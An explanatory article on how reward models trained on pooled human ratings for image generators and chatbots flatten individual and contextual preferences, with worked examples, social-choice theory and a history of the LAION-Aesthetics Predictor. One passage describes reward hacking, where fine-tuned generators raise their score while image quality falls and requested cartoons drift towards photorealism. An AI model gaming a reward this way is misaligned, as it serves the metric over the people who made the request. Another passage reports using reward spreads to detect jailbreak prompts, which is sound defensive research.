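# Do reward models trained on pooled ratings erase individual and contextual preferences?

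## How ratings become a reward, and what could be lost

A reward model is a program that learns from human judgements how to score an AI system's output. For example, someone types a request, called a prompt, such as "a lighthouse in a storm". An image generator produces a picture, and the reward model takes in both and returns a single number. Developers want that number because human judges are slow and expensive. Papers about images often call the program a human preference model. Chat assistants go through the same kind of training, with written answers in place of pictures.

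Developers usually merge judgements from many people into one training set, called pooled ratings, without modelling who gave each judgement. Pooling is almost necessary in practice when each person contributes only about a hundred choices, but it means using one score for people who may have wanted different things.

### Scores and choices

In some judgements, people score a single item. AVA contains people's scores for photographs, and Simulacra contains scores for generated images. Developers used both to train an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good a picture looks (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). In other judgements, a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one.

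Scores are hard to combine because one person's 7 may be another's 5. Choices between options avoid this problem but don't record how strong a preference is, so a faint preference counts as much as a passionate one. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment. Its annotators scored each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity, then ranked the four to nine images for that prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four images yields six pairs if there are no ties, and the reward model trained on these pairs.

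### From choices to a score

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

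Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output the person picked. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 pick A. A score gap of 0 gives an average penalty of 0.69, and a gap of 2 gives 0.67. A gap of 1 gives 0.58, which is about the minimum, because it predicts that about 73% of people pick A.

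That calculation used only the total, 73 to 27. A hundred people who each pick A about three times in four can produce the same total, and therefore the same fitted scores, as 73 people who always pick A and 27 who always pick B.

The formula also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Yet *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that developers train reward models on pairs and then use them to score images one at a time. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the assumption that permits this, which is that a preference depends on the qualities of each image separately, not on how the two interact. Under this assumption, an image has one score for a given prompt, regardless of who is looking.

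Three names recur in research on images:

- PickScore, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pick-a-Pic*, learned from 583,747 choices that 4,375 users of a web app made between images generated from their own prompts.
- ImageReward learned from 136,892 pairs of images covering 8,878 prompts, which annotators from a professional annotation company ranked, one annotator to a prompt.
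- The Human Preference Score, or HPS, has three versions. For the first, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, gathered 25,205 choices by 2,659 users of the chat platform Discord; HPS v2 rests on 798,090 choices by a team of 57 contractors; and for HPSv3 Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million comparisons, with 9 to 19 annotators on each pair in the main part and a filter for pairs on which they agreed.

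The method is still in use. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare images without knowing which systems made them. They also used PickScore.

### What developers do with the score

Kirstain and colleagues list four uses: building better training sets, picking the best of several samples, fine-tuning a generator, and comparing systems. Some of these uses can take more away from a user than others.

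Filtering happens before the generator is trained, so the generator has little chance to learn a style that the filter removes. An aesthetic predictor helped select the training images for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor to choose photographs for the HPSv3 dataset, keeping the top 10% in each category, so the preferences built into an older scorer shaped the data for a newer one.

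Picking the best of several samples is a milder way to use a reward model because it leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces a batch, and the reward model's scores determine which sample is selected. When Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to select from 64 images per prompt, human judges preferred the selected image to Stable Diffusion's ordinary output in 73% of comparisons. A user who dislikes the selected image could in principle look through the other 63, if the product shows them.

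Ranking image generators doesn't change their images, but it influences which one developers release and which one customers buy. On prompts from real users, ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did. Leaderboards such as Arena's also pool preferences, by ranking systems directly on people's votes. Ban and colleagues raised one generator, FLUX.2-dev, by 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, a 69-point lead means that about 60% of votes would go to the new version and 40% to the old one.

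### Fine-tuning and the penalty

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the generator π that maximizes

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and π_ref is the reference model, which is the generator before fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily the generator is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

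The best π has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each output, require the probabilities to sum to one, and rearrange. The logarithm of the new probability equals the logarithm of the old one, plus r/β, plus a constant. Hence

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

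Fine-tuning reweights the reference model's outputs towards those with high reward, and a small β makes this reweighting strong. Suppose the reference model produced only A and B from the earlier example, equally often, and their rewards differed by 1.

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

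At β = 1, the generator makes A exactly as often as people chose it. At β = 0.1, it almost never makes B, although 27 people in 100 chose B. The votes are the same in every row, so how much of the disagreement remains in the output depends heavily on β, a training setting unrelated to anyone's taste.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the generator close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. In practice it protects variety less well than the formula suggests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, point out that the penalty affects only images that the generator still produces. Once the generator stops producing a low-scoring kind of image during training, it no longer receives the signal that would bring that kind back.

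A steep tilt also magnifies the reward model's errors. When Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev against either PickScore or their own Arena reward model alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not make the output better for people. They also saw images drift towards photorealism when prompts explicitly asked for a cartoon.

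Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train a generator directly on the choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty. This saves an engineering step but still pools the choices.

### Different people, different purposes

Xu and colleagues concede that a single reward model does not represent the variety of human aesthetics, and they suggest training several. Some of that variety is individual preference, where people who make the same request like different results. For example, two cousins ask for a portrait of their grandmother, and one wants soft light while the other wants every wrinkle. The rest is contextual preference, since what a person wants can change with the request or purpose. An illustrator who loves polished photographs may need a crude pencil sketch for a storyboard.

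Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that many of the comparisons annotators make are "non-basic", a term they borrow from the economist Amartya Sen. A basic judgement is supposed to hold in all circumstances, while a non-basic one could change with the circumstances. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it.

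*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that shaped a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context in nearly every pooled dataset, so more data from strangers will not help a reward model tell the two cousins apart. Purpose is hidden only to the extent that the prompt leaves it out. If the prompt contains the word "cartoon", the reward model can use it, and a photorealistic result points to a fault in the fitting or the fine-tuning. If the prompt doesn't reveal the purpose, even human judges struggle. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which image the app's users had picked, without knowing what the users had in mind. They scored 68.0%, and PickScore, which also lacked that information, scored 70.5%, on a measure that gives half credit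 for some ties and on which random guessing earns 56.8%.

Pooling ratings can fail people in two opposite ways. It can favour a compromise that most people find acceptable but few like best. Imagine three equal groups that each prefer a different style, all rank a fourth style second, and dislike the remaining two. When raters compare the fourth style with any of the others, two of the three groups choose it, so it gets the highest score although it is nobody's favourite. Pooling can also favour what the larger or more active group likes best. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the few customers who need it lose a great deal.

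*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two dangers: a large group's strong preference can be diluted, and a rare preference can be smoothed away. The same fitting procedure can cause either one, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. A user's influence also depends on how many ratings they give. The Pick-a-Pic app at first let each user make up to 1,000 choices, while the average in the training set is about 133 per user, so one very active user can outweigh several occasional ones.

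### Three questions for any case

Whether a particular reward model has overridden anyone's preferences depends on whether people really disagreed, at which step the disagreement was lost, and whether those affected minded.

Split votes alone do not show that people have different preferences, because some raters hurry and some pairs are nearly identical. In the HPS v2 test set, annotators agreed 65% of the time when both images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93% when one came from GLIDE, an older generator. Many of the split votes there may reflect close calls. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in datasets for language models by cause and traced most of them to things like vague requests and differences in response style, rather than noise. Consistency is better evidence of a difference in taste, because a careless rater would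 not keep making the same unusual choice.

Whether a lost preference can be recovered depends on the step at which it was lost. Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous identifier for each user, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used those identifiers to rebuild the separate histories of 631 of the most active users. That dataset therefore keeps information about individual taste, which is lost only when someone fits a single score for all users. In HPS v2, some information was lost earlier. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts with fewer style words before generating the images, partly because contradictory style words confused annotators. In the original collection, 28.5% of prompts contained "artstation", the name of a site for digital artists. Refitting the scores cannot recover a style preference that the rewriting removed. Other losses happen after the scores are fitted,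 when a developer sets β low or shows only the top sample.

Measuring outputs can show homogenization, meaning that outputs grow more alike across people or requests, but it cannot show whether users mind, and some may be glad of it. Human raters preferred the images that PickScore selected to the generator's ordinary output, with a win rate of 71.4%, which is good evidence that pooled taste pleases people on average. The win rate does not show whether the remaining judgements were spread across all the raters or came from the same few people each time. Only the second pattern would mean that PickScore repeatedly goes against particular people's taste.

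## What pooling does to disagreement: a worked example

Suppose raters compare three pictures of the same old house, one grainy, one glossy and one middling. Half the raters are grain fans, who value the grainy picture at 3, the middling one at 1 and the glossy one at −3. The other half are gloss fans, who value the glossy picture at 3, the middling one at 1 and the grainy one at −3. Each rater chooses between two pictures with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own values. The reward model's training data records the choices but not who made them, so a rater's group is hidden context.

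### Two tastes, one score

A grain fan values the grainy picture 2 points above the middling one, so they pick middling only 12% of the time. A gloss fan values middling 4 points above grainy and picks it 98% of the time. With equal groups, middling wins 55% of these comparisons. By symmetry, it also beats glossy 55% of the time, while grainy and glossy split evenly. A reward model reproduces all three results exactly by scoring middling 0.20 above the other two, so it gives the highest reward to a picture that neither group likes best.

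This happens only because raters don't always pick the picture they value more. If they did, all three pairs would split 50–50 and the pictures would tie. Middling wins because gloss fans almost never choose grainy over middling, while grain fans choose middling over grainy a little more often. So the choices do carry a little information about how strongly people feel, but it comes from their inconsistency.

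If both groups value the middling picture at −1 instead of 1, it wins only 45% of its comparisons and comes last. The tipping point is 0, halfway between the values of a favourite and a hated picture. In the final case, the middling picture is back at 1 and grain fans make up 60% of the raters. The table gives each picture's win rate, averaged over its two rivals.

| Grain fans / gloss fans | Value of middling | Grainy wins | Middling wins | Glossy wins | Top reward | Highest average value |
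|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1 | 47.5% | 55.1% | 47.5% | Middling | Middling |
| 50 / 50 | −1 | 52.5% | 44.9% | 52.5% | Grainy and glossy tie | Grainy and glossy tie |
| 60 / 40 | 1 | 56.8% | 55.1% | 38.2% | Grainy | Middling |

Pooling favours the bland picture only when raters like it well enough and the two groups are similar in size. With a 60/40 split, the majority's favourite wins, and 40% of the raters get the picture they hate.

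Pooling still lowers the average value people get in every row, though. A generator given each user's group could give everyone a picture worth 3 to them, whereas no single picture here averages more than 1. Fitting the pooled ratings better cannot close that gap, because the model would still have no information about who is asking.

### What strong optimization adds

Turning rewards into pictures is a separate step from fitting the reward model, and it can remove far more of the disagreement. Suppose people split 60/40 between two outputs, and the reward model accurately records this as a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference model makes both outputs equally often, β = 1 reproduces the 60/40 mix, just as it preserved the 73–27 split earlier. At β = 0.1, with the same rewards, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the mix is roughly 98/2.

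A user who looks at four samples has an 87% chance of seeing the minority's output at least once under the 60/40 mix, and about a 7% chance under the 98/2 mix. In the three-picture example, with 60% grain fans and a reference model that produces each picture equally often, β = 1 gives 39% grainy, 37% middling and 24% glossy pictures. At β = 0.1, glossy pictures fall to 0.4%, although 40% of raters like them best.

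Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means fitting a reward model and then fine-tuning on it.) They imagine 51% of raters preferring one answer and 49% the other. A reward model that captures this split perfectly still gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so maximizing reward with no KL penalty produces that answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward, and says the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

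The penalty also biases the generator towards whatever the reference model already did. At β = 1, the new odds between two outputs are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in the votes. If the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, and 60% of people prefer B, fine-tuning still leaves A at 86%. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points are common in language models. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more probabilities and so tends to be lower.

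For plausible answers, their remedy replaces the pull towards the reference model with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best generator reproduces the reward model's proportions. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. The text became somewhat less predictable, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 4.82 to 5.64.

Matching the proportions is worthwhile if users see many outputs, but it does less for someone who sees only one. If a generator hands out the two outputs at random in a 60/40 mix, people get the one they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas giving everyone the majority's output would satisfy 60%. A generator that doesn't know who is asking therefore has to trade off preserving variety against satisfying individuals.

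### Pooled choices as an election

The win rates in the table determine which picture gets the top reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, standard preference learning with hidden context ranks outputs in exactly the order of their Borda counts. In a Borda count election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For pooled choices, an output's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater picks it over another output.

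Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has minimized the average penalty, a tiny change to any one score no longer helps. Working out the slope of the penalty for output y and setting it to zero gives

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = average over z of P(y over z)

where z runs over the outputs that y might face. The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is its actual win rate, the Borda count. Raising a score always raises the predicted win rate against the same field. An output with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. In the 60/40 row of the table, grainy's 56.8% against middling's 55.1% translates into a lead of about 0.05.

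The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. Real reward models are neural networks whose scores all depend on shared parameters, so even the most basic guarantee can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features can score B above A even when every annotator prefers A. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This implements a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an output beats and ignores the margins. A 55–45 split then enters the data as if it were unanimous.

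A Borda winner also depends on which other candidates are included. Grainy wins in the 60/40 case, but suppose we add a second glossy picture almost identical to the first. Middling does better than grainy against glossy pictures (64% to 60%), so the addition helps it more. Its average win rate is now 57.9% to grainy's 57.8%, and it gets the top reward, though nobody's taste has changed. Near-duplicates are hard to avoid when a generator supplies the candidates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving less weight to outputs that have many similar alternatives, which works if the developer can specify which outputs count as similar.

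Raters can also exploit the rule. If the gloss fans in the 60/40 case always voted for middling over their own favourite, middling's win rate would rise to 73% and grainy would lose. The gloss fans would then get a picture worth 1 to them instead of −3. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count creates this incentive to misreport. However, raters would need to know roughly how others vote, and most paid annotators have little reason to try.

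### When the ranking matches average utility

A natural standard for a pooled reward is average utility, the value of an output averaged over all people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning ranks outputs by average utility if hidden context shifts each person's value for an output from the average by a random amount, and these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Carelessness or passing moods might produce such deviations, but differences in taste usually don't, because someone who loves the grainy picture is likely to dislike the glossy one.

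The two standards can agree by chance, as they do in both 50/50 rows of the table, but they disagree in the 60/40 row. There, grainy's average value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, while middling is worth 1 to everyone, yet grainy gets the higher reward. In this example, grainy gets a higher reward than middling once grain fans exceed about 58% of raters, but its average value is higher only above 67%. Between those points, pooling picks the majority's favourite even though the compromise would be better on average.

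The reason is clearest if people always choose the output they value more. An output's Borda count is then its average percentile in people's individual rankings. Someone may loathe the picture they rank last or find it only slightly dull, but it counts the same either way. This is why the college-advice chatbot neglects the Pell Grant. Underweighting strong feelings is not always a fault, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

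Preference learning can rank outputs incorrectly by average utility even when the majority favours the output with the higher average utility in every pair. A better algorithm can't always fix this, because two populations can make identical choices while differing in average utility. If people could instead score outputs by reporting their utilities on a common scale, ordinary least-squares fitting would recover the averages, but in practice there is no such scale.

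### Predicting a spread instead of a score

If a single number hides disagreement, a reward model could predict a range of numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version the model gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In other words, the model draws a score for each output from its own bell curve and asks how often A's draw is higher. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Training needs only the ordinary choices, with no record of who made them.

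Anonymous choices can reveal a spread in how people value a picture, but not with just the three pictures and equal groups. In that case, a single set of scores fits every win rate, so the data look as though identical, indecisive people had produced them. If we add a blurred picture that everyone values at −2, middling beats it 95% of the time, while grainy beats it only 63% of the time because most gloss fans prefer the blurred picture. A single scale based on grainy's results would predict that middling beats the blurred picture only 68% of the time. A wide spread in how people value grainy helps to explain the mismatch.

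Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers deliberately created hidden context by merging the halves without labeling which was which. They then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for.

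| Training data | r², mean and deviation | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, merged | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the merger, but a value of 0.53 indicates merged data in one and a single objective in the other. A developer could therefore compare datasets using the same version but couldn't conclude much from a single value. Detection was also probably easier here because the hidden context was a large, deliberate difference in instructions rather than a difference in taste.

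The spread helped spot jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The list-of-scores version did so for 32.1% when the researchers used its mean, but for 13.4% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. With that scoring, it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

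That kind of caution suits avoiding harmful answers but could make pictures blander. With accurate estimates of how widely people's values spread, the method would choose the middling picture even if everyone valued it at −1, because each of the other pictures is worth −3 to someone. The method detects disagreement about an output but doesn't identify who likes it.

### How far pooling can fall short

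In the 60/40 example, people got less average utility than they could have. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large this loss can get with a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained generator delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that no average utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible.

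Their assumptions are fairly favorable to the method. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own utilities. A number s, the same for everyone, sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) Comparisons are unlimited, the analysis treats one prompt at a time, and the generator can produce any mix of outputs.

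Some loss is unavoidable even so. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 when s is large. If people choose an output worth 0 over an output worth 1 only 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 19% of people value one special picture at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special picture at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At s = 4.6 every pair splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data suggest that nobody cares, yet the special picture is worth 2.3 times as much on average as any other. The minority's strong preference barely registers because a choice can't be more than 100% certain.

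Ordinary pooling can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, it picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion then grows at least in proportion to s and never exceeds the square of the expression above, which is about 5.5 for s = 4.6. These are worst cases, and the picture example is much milder. After rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, middling averages 0.67 and grainy 0.60, a ratio of 1.11. The same bounds apply to chatbot leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes.

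An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee about average utility. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, without first reducing the votes to scores. This can preserve disagreement when majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that a single Borda winner cannot represent such a lack of consensus. But if one output beats every other, Nash learning without a penalty produces only that one. In the 60/40 case that output is grainy, so the gloss fans never get an output they like, even though the guarantee about average utility still holds.

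In the most alarming result from Gölz and colleagues, the distortion of ordinary pooling can grow exponentially with s when fine-tuning must stay close to the reference model. In their construction, most comparisons involve an output that the reference model almost never makes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the two outputs that users will see. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original, examines this mismatch more closely, with a limit on extreme rewards, and defends the standard method as a decent way to serve average utility. The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about where training comparisons come from.

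More information from each person would also help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is not enough to tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions on how tastes vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater. Pick-a-Pic has far more than two per user.

### One person with two purposes

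One person whose preferences depend on context can produce the same result as two groups. Suppose a designer makes horror posters half the time and hotel advertisements the other half. For a horror poster, the designer values grainy at 3, middling at 1 and glossy at −3. For an advertisement, the values for grainy and glossy are swapped. If every prompt reads "an old house on a hill", the designer's choices look the same as those of the two equal groups. Middling gets the highest reward, even though the designer prefers grainy for horror posters and glossy for advertisements.

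If the designer states the purpose in the prompt, the reward model can learn opposite rankings for "a horror film poster of an old house" and "a hotel advertisement with an old house". With enough comparisons for each, the grainy picture's reward would be 6 higher than the glossy one's for the poster and 6 lower for the advertisement. Even at β = 1, an even-handed generator would make the grainy picture for 88% of horror posters and the glossy one for 0.2%.

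For this to work, the training data must include prompts that mention the purpose, and the raters must have judged with that purpose in mind. If they picked whichever picture they would rather hang on a wall, their choices would not reflect the word "horror" in the prompt. The reward model must also learn to use the word, which is harder if the word rarely appears.

Two people who type the same prompt are harder to tell apart. The reward model needs either information about them or a prompt that states their taste, such as "grainy, like an old film still". Many prompts give only a partial clue to taste. If 70% of the people who type "poster of an old house" want a horror poster, a grainy image gets the highest reward for that prompt, even when the hotel owner typed it.

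## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: whose average is it?

In 2022 Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the nonprofit LAION, built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to pick out the good-looking pictures in LAION-5B, the nonprofit's collection of more than 5 billion captioned images from the web. The predictor gives any image a score from about 1 to 10. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the score as a prediction of how much people would say they like the image. Most of the people whose ratings it learned from were hobby photographers voting on contest entries, and about 300 were AI enthusiasts.

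### From image to score

The predictor works from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar lists. The version Schuhmann used produces 768 numbers. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a reimplementation in a library of image-quality measures, shows the rest. Five layers of multiplication and addition reduce the 768 numbers to one. Because there are no nonlinear steps between the layers, they amount to a single weighted sum:

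score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the image's CLIP embedding, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every image. Training fits w and b to minimize the squared gap between the score and each training image's average rating. The predictor therefore ranks all images along one direction in the embedding space. If soft light raises the score of a wedding portrait, it also raises the score of a horror still, unless CLIP's embedding already encodes the combination of lighting and genre.

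Schuhmann also tried more flexible networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he preferred how the linear one ranked LAION-5B's images. Using a linear model probably reduced accuracy only slightly. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) found that ranking contest photographs along a single direction in a smaller CLIP model's embeddings gave a correlation of 0.71 with their average votes, compared with 0.73 for a nonlinear model.

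Unlike PickScore or ImageReward, the predictor takes no prompt. The purpose of an image is always hidden context, even if someone wrote it down.

### From score to training set

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published subsets at several cut-offs.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
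| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion's developers used the cut at 5. Two of them wrote in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* that version 1.4 was trained for 431,000 steps on images with no aesthetic cut, then for 740,000 on images scoring above 5. The model could therefore have learned low-scoring styles before the later training pulled it away from them. The two developers also warn that its output often defaults to white and western cultures, and they link this to the English captions, so that bias would exist without any aesthetic score.

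Much of what the filter removes, such as banner adverts, can be discarded without overriding anyone's taste in pictures. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which filtered 39 million LAION images by aesthetic score, describes the low-scoring images as unappealing, lacking colour and full of text.

Researchers also use the predictor to grade image generators. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) cites one group that measured a generator's aesthetics as the share of its images scoring above 6.5. Using the score to define good work is harder to defend than using it to filter out junk.

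### Who gave the ratings

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from data files, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video by Schuhmann. They traced its training data to three datasets.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 generated images | 26,730 logos |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
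| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of a photo contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |
| What a score judged | Fit and quality within a contest theme | The image on its own | The image on its own |

(Schuhmann's own account gives 15,000 logos.)

AVA supplies nearly all the votes, but its voters do not have nearly all the influence. Schuhmann included each dataset once, a choice he put down to his "subjective taste", and each image counts as one training example however many people rated it. One SAC rating therefore carries about 175 times the weight of one AVA vote. The 50 most active users gave 87.4% of SAC's ratings. If they rated a similar mix of images to other users, they set the target score for roughly 30% of the predictor's training examples.

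SAC came from a Discord bot that let people generate and rate images. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 40,000 prompts in the collection, but the predictor doesn't use them. The dataset's documentation describes the raters as largely western, educated and rich, and mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Most SAC images have a single rating, so their "average" is one person's opinion, and nobody can tell whether others would have disagreed.

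The LAION-Logos data, hosted on Hugging Face as *aesthetic logo ratings*, lists each volunteer's scores by username, with one score for professionalism and another for preference. One account has an entry for each of the first 40 logos. Some entries are −1, which looks like a code for "no rating" because the scale starts at 1, but the published averages include them. For example, one logo has preference entries of 3, 4, −1 and −1, and a listed average of 1.25. If Schuhmann trained on these averages without cleaning them, some logos got low scores that no rater gave. Logos make up only 6% of the training images, so the effect on photographs and paintings is probably small.

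### What the contest votes meant

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012), in *AVA*, took their photographs and votes from DPChallenge, an English-language site that runs themed contests. Each contest has a title, such as "Skyscape", and a short description, and members score the entries from 1 to 10. Every photograph in AVA has between 78 and 549 votes. The researchers kept the full distribution of votes and recorded each photograph's contest. They warned that without such context it is hard to know what a model trained on aesthetic scores has learned.

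Among photographs in AVA with similar averages, those that divided voters tended to have unusual subjects or techniques. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27. Its comments suggested that many voters found it funny, while others may have found it rude. Most vote distributions in AVA are roughly bell-shaped. If this one was too, about 9% of voters gave the photograph a 9 or a 10. For a photograph with the same average and a variance of 2, that share would be under 2%, but the predictor's training target would still be 5.46.

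Not all of the disagreement was about taste. Of the 20 contests with the lowest average variance, 11 had no set subject. Murray and colleagues think that when a contest has a specific brief, voters can also disagree about whether an entry meets it. A voter can admire a photograph and still mark it down for ignoring the theme.

A contest's theme also affected its average score. Entries for "Despair" averaged 4.79, for "Fear" 4.80 and for "Pain" 4.82, on a scale whose midpoint is 5.5. If the predictor scored such entries as voters did, a typical one would fall below Stable Diffusion's cutoff of 5, even if it suited the theme well. Dark themes may not fully explain the low scores, because the lowest-scoring of these contests was "At Rest", at 4.75. Abstract concepts may also be hard to photograph well.

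### Museum pictures and web captions

Taylor and colleagues then tested the finished predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and 4 other works. These are some of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
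|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
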